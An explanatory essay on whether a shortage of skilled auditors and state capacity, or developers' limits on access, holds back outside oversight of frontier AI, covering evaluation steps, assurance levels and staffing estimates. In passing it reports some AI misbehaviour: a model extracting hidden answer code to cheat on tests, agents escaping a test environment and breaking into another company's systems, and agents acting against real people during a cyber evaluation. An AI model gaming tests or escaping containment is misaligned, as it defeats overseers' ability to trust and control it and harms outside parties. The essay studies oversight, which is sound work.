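# Shortages of auditor expertise and state capacity as a limit on AI oversight

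## What does outside oversight of an AI developer need in order to work?

External oversight of an AI developer is scrutiny of its models and practices by people who do not work for it, whether public officials or staff of private bodies. The developers discussed here are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose ("frontier") models. These companies test their own models before release and publish some of the results. But they also have launch dates to meet, and their safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites that conflict of interest as one reason for outside scrutiny. Another is that a close-knit team tends to overlook its own mistakes.

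AI developers still face less outside scrutiny than aircraft makers do, and people who want more of it disagree about the main obstacle. Some point to a shortage of qualified people, money and institutions able to use whatever access developers grant. Others think developers' restrictions on access are the tighter limit. Judging between these views requires knowing what oversight work involves and what resources it needs.

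An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws. An audit checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, and may include evaluations. If an evaluation found that a model can write working attack code, an auditor would then ask what the company's own policy requires for such a model, whether the required safeguards are running, and who approved the release. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work based on deep access to non-public information. By that definition, it barely existed at the end of 2025, and most outside work so far has been evaluation.

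### Who does the work

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading models before and after release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model.

Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the centre's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre, then called CAISI, agreed terms for pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs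 Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has statutory power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet those rules by signing a Code of Practice, which commits them to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors.

The best-known private evaluators are two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives the EU AI Office technical help. Apollo's work includes testing whether models deceive. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to work out how public and private bodies should divide AI auditing. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical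 model tests, and that private firms under public supervision handle simpler tests and audits of governance and security.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, went through the usual steps.

METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR set out to assess two claims: that Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was keeping to the thresholds in its own policies or whether the model behaves as its makers intend. An evaluator needs staff time and some bargaining power to negotiate such terms before a review begins, since a developer with no duty to grant access can decline any term it dislikes.

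Assessors then get access to the model, usually through a connection to the developer's servers (an API) rather than as a file. METR had this access for 10 business days. Three months earlier, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning text, a setup guide for outside assessors and updated answers to a questionnaire. This step depends on access and on hours of work from the developer's staff, who have to set up safeguards and answer questions.

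Most of the tests have to exist before an evaluation begins. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators given three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or re-run failed tests. METR used five tasks on Opus 5.5, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a dataset that tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. Building a good task takes people who know both the subject and the odd ways models fail.

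The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. A model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed with better instructions, more attempts, or a scaffold (surrounding software that lets it use tools and work in many steps). An evaluator who stops too early will report that a dangerous ability is absent when it is only hidden. Elicitation takes skilled labour, and it also takes compute because every attempt is another run of the model.

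Outside oversight also needs a safe place to run tests. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and rethought how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work.

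Outside evaluators need people who understand the tasks well enough to decide which results should count, and more computing power alone does not meet that need. When METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard suite of software tasks, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The final measurement depended heavily on how METR detected such runs and how it treated them.

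METR drafted the report, Anthropic reviewed it, and the agreed text went into the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. (OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.) In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 remains far from substituting for the company's research staff, and notes in one sentence that external testing was consistent with this. Anthropic alone then decided whether to release the model, and METR could inform that decision but had no power to delay it.

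### Five inputs

These steps require five inputs: access, skilled people, compute and materials, time, and authority to act. Access covers both the model and the records about it. Compute and materials include the runs and the secure environments that house them. Time mainly means the days between when overseers receive a model and when the developer releases it. Authority is the power to obtain a model from a reluctant developer and to ensure that findings have consequences.

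Stein and colleagues use a shorter list: staff and money, expertise, and access to information. Time and authority should be listed separately because a well-staffed body can lack either. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, yet when Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that both companies might keep new models from it, the institute could not issue any order in response. The institute also says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers.

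One input can partly substitute for another. A bigger team can do more in ten days than a small one, and a cooperative developer reduces the need for legal powers. But substitution reaches its limits fairly quickly. For example, almost no auditor would learn much from full access to a model's internals if it lasted only three days.

### What each kind of access can show

Evaluators classify access to a model by how much of its internals they can see. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the model's reasoning text or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives them full use of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so they can inspect its internal states and retrain it. Definitions vary, and Charnock and colleagues classify reasoning text as black-box access, while Brundage and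 colleagues classify it as grey-box.

Black-box access is enough to show that a model can do something, such as write working attack code for a particular flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. It gives weaker evidence that a model can't do something, because evaluators can't try every input, and an untried one may contain a phrase that switches on bad behaviour (a backdoor).

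Grey-box access helps explain a failure. Reasoning text can show that a model understood the task and chose to decline it or underperform. Probabilities help evaluators measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries, an evaluator who only reads outputs needs about 100,000 samples, on average, to see it once, whereas one who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is directly. Neither reasoning text nor probabilities can reliably show whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it.

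Evaluators with white-box access can test whether an ability that seems absent comes back when they alter the model's internal states as it runs, or retrain it towards a goal of their own. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists stronger attacks, closer interpretation and retraining as the benefits of this access. But evaluators cannot learn from the weights alone whether the company keeps a stronger model for internal use, or whether its staff skipped a step before launch.

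To answer some questions, auditors need records such as incident reports, logs of computing use and minutes of decisions, as well as interviews with staff. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. A release checklist and its approvals can show that a company followed its own rules, but not that the model is safe. Some assessments are mainly about the company itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up work inside the company, and it relied on non-public evidence. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

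### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues turn these differences into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much confidence an outsider can place in an audit's conclusions, whether or not they favour the company. Audits at a low level can catch mistakes, but only the higher levels address deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues describe the costs below as very uncertain.

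| Level | Length | What auditors can see | Who does it | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several model versions, reasoning text, a few internal documents | One organisation or small team | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, safety documents, decision records, staff interviews | Accredited evaluators, with outside specialists where needed | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
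| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | Several accredited auditors and many subcontractors | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

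At AAL-1, an auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and might conclude that three weeks of API testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This would expose sloppiness or cherry-picked results, but probably not a hidden training run. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to hold up even if the company cheats at every opportunity, and Brundage and colleagues envision it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

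Higher assurance levels require more expertise as well as more access. A small team with good test suites can manage AAL-1. The grey-box access of AAL-2 is of little use without people who can use a model's internals to detect deliberate underperformance, and this level also requires people to read safety documents critically and interview staff. AAL-3 requires interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, and engineers to run continuous monitoring. AAL-4 adds cryptographers, hardware specialists who can test chips for tampering, and inspectors, some perhaps with security clearances. Expertise also depends on access to be useful, since an interpretability researcher with only an API can do little.

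AAL-1 is feasible now, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. Parts of AAL-2 have since appeared. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text, but the assessment window was one month and AAL-2 calls for several. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. More access and more auditors would not be enough to reach either level, because both depend partly on methods that nobody has yet made practical.

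## How can one tell which need is holding oversight back?

Almost every overseer lacks something, so a list of shortages is a poor guide to what would help. A finance ministry deciding whether to pay for twenty more evaluators needs to know which shortage is limiting oversight now. The capacity view and the access view lead to different recommendations.

### The two views and who holds them

On the capacity view, more people, money, compute or institutional speed would improve oversight a good deal at today's level of access, while more access would add little. On the access view, extra hiring would add little, but overseers would learn much more with their current staff and money if developers let them see and test more. Which view is right can vary between overseers and over time. For example, the capacity view could be right about a national regulator in the same month that the access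 view is right about METR.

People who stress capacity mostly write about governments. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on security policy, describes expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. An October 2026 Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, calls on the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make recruits give up their investments. It asks Congress for a special hiring authority for AI experts and a part-time reserve of technologists. The institute also wants more money for the federal testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and since renamed. Stein and colleagues share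 part of this view and think a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of auditing staff.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a narrower shortage. Writing test questions hard enough to separate the best models takes someone with deep knowledge of a profession, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, an understanding of how AI systems fail, and the ability to design a valid test. Few people have all four, and beyond some point, extra evaluators who lack that combination add little to the hardest tests. If that is right, the number of evaluators could double without easing this shortage.

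Charnock and colleagues stress access. They want developers to give outside evaluators more access to the model, more technical information and more time, with technical, legal and physical safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman's 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* was an early complaint about lack of access. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access after that. Stein-Perlman wanted outsiders to test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, ideally with the freedom to publish their results. METR's access has grown a great deal since the post.

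Many authors hold that both limits matter. Brundage and colleagues ask for deep access, an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that supervises the auditors of listed companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers start hosting evaluators inside the company now, and says that the supply of evaluators will have to grow. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, any expansion of METR's auditing depends on whether governments mandate access and companies grant it, and on whether METR can hire without pulling people away from its research.

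Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) think the problem starts with too little demand for audits. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, they counted fewer than twenty published outside audits and assessments of deployed AI systems over a decade in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They argue that "capacity follows funded demand", and they want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their funding.

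The same work also calls state capacity the binding constraint, but by that it means a government's ability to act on an AI system's output, for example by getting a landslide warning to the village. Its evidence comes from tools for welfare, health care and farming, whose effects outsiders can often observe. Outsiders can observe much less about an unreleased model inside a frontier developer, so the work's finding that evaluators seldom need a model's weights may not apply there.

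### Oversight as the smallest of its inputs

A simple model makes the idea of a binding limit exact. Let S be the number of thorough tests that an overseer's staff can complete in a year, C the number that its compute budget covers, and A the number of models to which developers give it adequate access. Then

tests completed = min(S, C, A).

Each test needs all three inputs. If the compute money runs out after three tests, a fourth can't happen, however many evaluators are available. Adding more of one input therefore allows more tests only if that input is the one that runs out first.

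Suppose an institute has 36 technical staff who spend half their time on testing, which gives 18 person-years of testing a year. If one thorough test takes 4 person-years, the staff can test 4.5 models a year. The compute budget is enough to test 3, and developers offer access to 10.

| Illustrative case | Staff allow | Compute allows | Access allows | Tests a year | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
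| Starting point | 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | Compute |
| Twice the staff | 9 | 3 | 10 | 3 | Compute |
| Twice the compute | 4.5 | 6 | 10 | 4.5 | Staff |
| Twice the staff and the compute | 9 | 6 | 10 | 6 | Compute |
| Access cut to 2 models | 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Access |

At the starting point, the institute could lose a third of its staff and still finish 3 tests. Its director could truthfully say that there are too few people, since 36 staff can cover fewer than half of the models on offer, but hiring more would not increase the number of tests until someone paid for more compute. Doubling the compute budget would raise the number of tests only to 4.5, because staff would then become the limit.

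The general idea comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advised governments with long lists of recommended reforms and little political capital to look for the constraint whose removal would do most for growth. They also expected the main constraint to change over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002 suggested that weak institutions had become the main constraint.

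Their algebra is less rigid than the smallest-input model. It splits the gain from easing one distortion in an economy into a direct effect and side effects on every other distorted activity. They recommend ranking reforms by the direct effect because the side effects are so hard to work out in advance. The smallest-input model leaves out side effects, and in AI oversight some of them are large.

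### Where the model fails

One input to an audit can replace another. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the extent of this substitution. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of the target model a probe had access to, how many queries it could make, and how large the probe was. They could then identify which combinations produced equally good audits.

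How well one resource could substitute for another depended heavily on the task. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, queries and probe size mattered more than access. Access to the model's internals was decisive when the probe had to detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real response for its response to a different input. For detecting lies by four large language models, initial access to the hidden layers was crucial, while more data and a larger probe helped modestly. A larger probe also helped detect kinds of lie that were absent from the training data, but more access did not always do so.

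Goyal and colleagues conclude that when a company refuses an auditor access to a model's internals, the auditor could sometimes bargain for more data or compute instead. This is good evidence against the idea that audits need these resources in strictly fixed proportions. It is weaker evidence about the shortage that most worries proponents of the capacity view, because human skill was not among the three resources studied, and two of the tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves.

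Still, skilled labour and access trade off in practice. Deeper access saves labour, for instance when auditors can read output probabilities instead of sampling a large number of outputs. Skilled auditors can also learn a lot from shallow access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires that audited a system for predicting teenage pregnancies in Salta, Argentina. The laboratory reverse-engineered the system from its published methodology and found that the training data was contaminated.

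Over a longer period, auditors with access to AI systems become more skilled. *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out that a highly qualified professional who doesn't know what AI systems can do will write poor tests of them, and people mostly learn this by working with the systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say their own assessments cost little because they had learned where to look from several hundred earlier ones.

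An institute learns the parts of the job that others let it do. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. No document shows Kenya's institute running one, though it may have been able to. Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap". For any shortage, they ask whether more resources would fix it or whether the terms of access have to change. Compute credits from a developer, for example, look like capacity, but the developer can withdraw them.

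Skill also affects access, because an overseer without it does not know what access to demand. For example, a regulator cannot ask for a version of a model without its usual safeguards unless it knows that this version would make a test more informative. Legislators likewise need skill to know what to require. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. As Goyal and colleagues note, this duty did not apply when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Political bargaining may explain the wording just as well as a lack of foresight, but closing the gap would still have required someone to notice it.

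This feedback can keep an overseer weak, because staff with little expertise ask for little access, get little, and so learn little. In the worked example, staff who can test 4.5 models but have access to only 2 for several years would probably lose some of that ability. Access that adds no tests this year may still be worth having if it trains people for next year.

Charnock and colleagues warn that wider access raises the risk of leaks and takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to build and run the safeguards. If the overseer can't use the access, those harms bring no benefit. Their point also makes the two views harder to tell apart, since a developer may refuse access partly because it has too few staff.

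### Tests borrowed from growth diagnostics

Asking the parties which need is holding oversight back won't settle the question, because either answer can serve an interest. A developer can justify disclosing less by saying that regulators are too weak to use or protect what it gives them. An agency that wants a larger budget has reason to stress its lack of staff, and an evaluator whose report is thin can blame the developer's terms. The contributors to Brundage and colleagues' paper include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from a larger audit sector, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for a foundation that carries out audits. These interests don't make anyone's claims wrong, but they are a reason to look at what people do and what they give up.

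Hausmann and colleagues did this for Brazil and El Salvador. Both countries saved little, and their workforces were poorly schooled by Latin American standards. In Brazil, however, borrowers paid real overnight interest rates of over 30% in 1998, and the few educated workers earned some of the highest returns to schooling in the region. Capital and skills were scarce relative to demand. El Salvador's interest rates were among the lowest in the region, and its returns to schooling were below average. When Salvadorans abroad sent home much more money, total investment barely changed. Businesses there lacked projects worth funding, so more savings would not have helped. By the same reasoning, a low count of AI evaluators does not show that evaluators are the binding limit.

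*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned this reasoning into a general method. Santos and Hani apply its four tests to skills in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. They also distinguish a country with too few skilled people from one where firms cannot reach the skilled people it has. CNAS's complaint is closer to the second case, because the experts exist but work for the developers. Better pay and faster hiring would address that problem, whereas new training courses would mainly address a real shortage of skilled people.

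Mercer-Blackman objects in *Constraints to growth* that this method seldom yields priorities, because one can show almost any problem to be a major constraint in some context. The best protection against this is to run every test on access as well as on staff and compute. Santos and Hani insist on this, arguing that skills are the binding constraint only when they are scarcer than the inputs that go with them.

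The price test looks at what people pay for the scarce input. High salaries for evaluators would support the capacity view, though where governments cap pay, the shortage shows up as unfilled posts instead. Access has no posted price, but the restrictions evaluators accept to get it indicate how scarce it is. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was carried out by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Adding more researchers under the same terms would not have allowed them to query the model.

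Another test is whether easing a limit changes results. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. If its assessments become deeper or more frequent while developers' terms stay the same, money was holding it back. If METR receives the money and still has to wait for models, its case will look more like El Salvador's. Four developers also gave METR access to their most capable internal models early in 2026, so a fair before-and-after comparison would have to use assessments done on similar terms.

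People also spend money and effort to get around a limit that is holding them back. The Buenos Aires laboratory used reverse engineering because it lacked access. The EU AI Office is working around a shortage of staff when it takes technical help from METR, as is a government that sets up a part-time reserve of experts. Since both kinds of workaround exist, it is useful to compare how much each overseer spends on each kind.

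The last test is whether those who depend least on the scarce input do best. Santos and Hani call it "Camels and Hippos" because a visitor who sees many camels and few hippos in a desert can infer that water is scarce. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, as one would expect if access were the scarce input. But deep audits also require rarer skills, so one would expect the same pattern if capacity were the scarce input.

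Open-weight models, which anyone can download, help show whether oversight is limited by access or by a shortage of people or compute. If outsiders do plenty of deep work on these models and little on closed ones, access is probably the limit. If they do little on either, a shortage of people or compute is more likely. Goyal and colleagues examined the hidden layers of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in their lie-detection experiment, a small example of deep work on open models. The comparison works only for tests of models, because downloading the weights doesn't provide the developer's incident reports or records of its decisions.

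## How many qualified evaluators are there, and how many are needed?

Probably only a few hundred people outside the companies that build frontier AI evaluate it full time, according to an estimate Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026 from public information about the main organisations. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction's public auditor alone might need hundreds of staff. Together, the two figures support the capacity view less strongly than they appear to, because they count different people and both depend on what an evaluator has to be able to do.

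### The skills an audit team combines

Evaluating AI systems requires several professions. Stein and colleagues assign machine-learning engineers to benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), security professionals to the defences around a model, compliance auditors to governance, and social scientists to effects on users and society. Adversarial tests, which try to make a model behave dangerously, need machine-learning engineers working with experts in the relevant danger. For example, an engineer may get a model to answer a question about a pathogen, but a biologist must judge whether the answer would help anyone do harm.

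Rare skills usually cost more, so Stein and colleagues used salaries as a rough measure of how specialised each industry's auditors must be. In 2024 a deep-learning engineer earned about $150,000 or $182,000, depending on the salary website. A nuclear cybersecurity analyst earned $122,000 and a financial accountant $85,000 to $95,000. These are averages for whole occupations, and an engineer who also knows how models cheat on tests is presumably harder to find.

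Most of the labour in evaluation goes into designing tests and interpreting the results. According to Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), one good suite of tests can occupy a small research team for months, and running the tests is often only about a tenth of the total effort. In SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects, many problems turned out to be unsolvable or to leave out necessary information, and producing a reliable version took many skilled engineers, who checked each problem by hand. Models can't yet take over the design work. When METR asked them to devise new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Interpretation is hard even with unusual access, as METR found that much of the evidence redacted from its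 October assessment at Anthropic had several plausible readings.

Developers are the best place to learn this work because they have the largest models and the most computing power. They also pay very well. METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that arguments about a model's safety increasingly depend on details of how developers train it and build its safeguards. METR therefore has to compete directly for people who might otherwise work for a developer. The founder called hiring excellent researchers and engineers the central constraint on METR's work, and said that fundraising limited hiring because developers' pay was rising so fast. The post was partly an appeal for donations, so the founder had reason to stress what money could buy. Still, METR has acted on the concern about pay. Its *Careers* page offers base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs, although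 as a non-profit it has no shares to offer.

### Counting the people outside government

METR's website lists 27 technical and 6 operations staff, in addition to leadership and policy staff. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research at 15 to 20 people. Other private evaluators, such as SecureBio (biological risks) and Transluce (tests that use a model's internals), are more specialized. Even with the UK institute's 100 or more technical staff, the total is in the low hundreds.

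A looser definition of "evaluator" gives a much larger number. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2024 British government study that found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom, with more than 12,500 employees. Only 84 of those firms specialise in it, and "assurance" covers much more than testing frontier models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also cite a survey in which only 37% of self-described algorithmic auditors had ever taken part in an audit. The British figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people could test whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack.

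The narrow count, by contrast, misses biologists on short contracts, penetration testers (security specialists whom companies hire to break into their own systems) and academics who evaluate models alongside other research. Brundage and colleagues regard universities as a large reserve, because many graduate students, postdocs and professors already have much of the technical skill and could use the extra income. They would need further training in audit work. But the narrow count also includes administrators, as well as researchers who spend only part of their time on assessments.

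The number of people who graduate from training programmes is a poor guide to the supply of evaluators. Graduates add to the supply only if they take jobs as evaluators, and developers can recruit from the same classes. Brundage and colleagues want formal courses and experience on teams drawn from several organisations, and counting graduates doesn't measure that experience.

Evaluation teams are so small that one project can occupy much of an organisation's staff. The capability report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had eleven contributors, including eight of METR's 27 listed technical staff. In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices to examine its AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR has piloted risk assessments with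 five companies, and placing six people at each would take 30, more than all the technical staff it lists.

### What other regulators' staffing implies

Stein and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of how many auditors a government needs. They examined nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, covering aircraft safety, medical-device software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each regime, they estimated how many people at the public body collect or judge audit evidence, in full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full-time work for a year). They divided this by the industry's annual revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

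The scaled comparison excludes the defence-contractor regime, because its staff data were incomplete, and the online-platform regime, because it was European. The table shows the other seven. Its last column repeats the calculation for an industry with $100 billion in revenue, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Regime | Public audit staff (FTE) | FTE per $1 billion | Scaled to $25 billion, as published | Scaled to $100 billion |
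|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 | about 6,700 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.92 | 600–900 | about 2,900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.58 | 250–400 | about 1,400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.54 | 100–200 | about 650 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 0.24 | under 30 | about 24 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.19 | under 30 | about 19 |
| Accounting | 2 | about 0 | under 30 | 1 or 2 |

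Stein and colleagues argue that an AI auditor should have roughly as many staff as public bodies in similarly dangerous and concentrated industries. If AI resembles nuclear power, aviation or medical devices, a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of full-time equivalent staff. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up 70 to 90% of the relevant staff in aviation and medical devices. Stein and colleagues also expect that some audits will need up to a dozen people to gather evidence about a single threat.

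The precise numbers are unreliable. Stein and colleagues reached 1,822 for aviation by assuming that the Federal Aviation Administration divides its staff equally among the tasks in its budget documents. The 2 FTE for accounting are officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission who handle the PCAOB's board appointments and budget. Accounting needs a great many auditors, but few of them work for the government, and the figure leaves out both the PCAOB's own staff, who inspect audit firms, and the private accountants who do the audits.

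The nuclear figure is even weaker. Its denominator is the American market for nuclear-plant cybersecurity, which Stein and colleagues put at about $0.36 billion, whereas the aviation figure uses the revenue of the commercial aircraft business. Dividing by the revenue of nuclear power would give a much lower ratio. The published ratio of 66.67 is also inconsistent with its inputs, since 36 staff divided by 0.36 is 100; it would fit 24 staff. The figure for power-grid cybersecurity also has a tiny denominator.

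Without the two cybersecurity rows, aviation and medical devices still give a range of 100 to 900, so the estimate of hundreds still holds. That estimate depends more on the comparison with dangerous industries. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on factors such as possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and market concentration. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. They gave advanced AI a range of 1.7 to 2.86. A government that accepts the bottom of that range could leave most audits to private firms and employ far fewer people itself. The case for hundreds of public auditors therefore depends on a judgement about how dangerous AI is, which can't be made from staffing data.

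### More revenue does not mean as many more audits

The AI industry has grown greatly since 2024, and under this method every doubling of revenue doubles the staff required. At $100 billion in revenue, the aviation ratio implies about 2,900 auditors, more than Stein and colleagues counted for American aviation itself. That seems implausible for an industry with a handful of frontier developers. Revenue can rise because more customers use the same model, without a matching rise in the number of models to test before release. More customers may still create more work after release, when auditors investigate incidents and effects on users. Stein and colleagues call their estimate a simplistic first attempt and note that demand for audits need not follow the industry's size. They also counted how many people regulators employ without measuring whether that is enough.

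Estimating the work needed for each model avoids the revenue problem. Stein and colleagues asked experts how many people it would take to audit one foundation model, and 11 replied: three each from AI developers, regulators and non-profits, and two from universities. For the next one to three years, assuming high risk, the experts estimated that automated benchmarks would need one to three people for a week. Four other kinds of test would need far more people: expert attempts to draw out dangerous knowledge, tests of capabilities and tendencies with added software tools, studies of how people interact with the model, and studies of its wider effects on society. The experts estimated that each would need 10 to 100 people for a month, so a single test could occupy all of METR's listed technical staff.

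The low ends of the estimates for all the model tests, including management and judging the results, add up to about 47 person-months, and the high ends to about 430. That is roughly 4 to 36 person-years for one model, and the low end matches the 4 person-years in the worked example above. Each estimate is an 80% confidence interval, so adding the ends exaggerates the spread. Testing ten models a year this way would take between 40 and 360 full-time staff. Designing the tests would take additional work, although evaluators can use one suite on many models.

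On these figures, a few hundred evaluators could be enough or far too few, depending mainly on how deep the audits go. Brundage and colleagues reach a similar view by different reasoning. They think outside organisations could probably cover the industry at the lower assurance levels by drawing on academics and other firms, but could not immediately meet demand if every frontier developer wanted an audit at the highest levels. The argument that capacity limits oversight is therefore much stronger for deep audits of whole companies than for basic tests of models. Timing also matters, because developers choose their own launch dates, and three releases in one month would strain a workforce that could easily handle them over a year.

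### Independence rules shrink the pool

The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for a developer, and many still own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any equity they hold in it. They don't recommend excluding all shareholders because that could leave too few qualified people.

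Former employees of a private company may have no quick way to sell their shares. Newsroom America mentions Anthropic's recent stock-market flotation, which should eventually make selling easier for its former staff. Flotation also creates a milder conflict of interest, because anyone who owns an index fund may then own a small piece of the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting existing rules on indirect investments to such cases.

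Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Making people wait after leaving a developer excludes them while their knowledge is freshest, and a wait after leaving an auditor may deter young engineers who want to keep the option of a developer's salary. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, under a lead auditor with no such ties. The risk is that the lead auditor signs off on work that the subcontractor really controls. The arrangement would keep more specialists available but do little to increase the number of people who can lead an audit.

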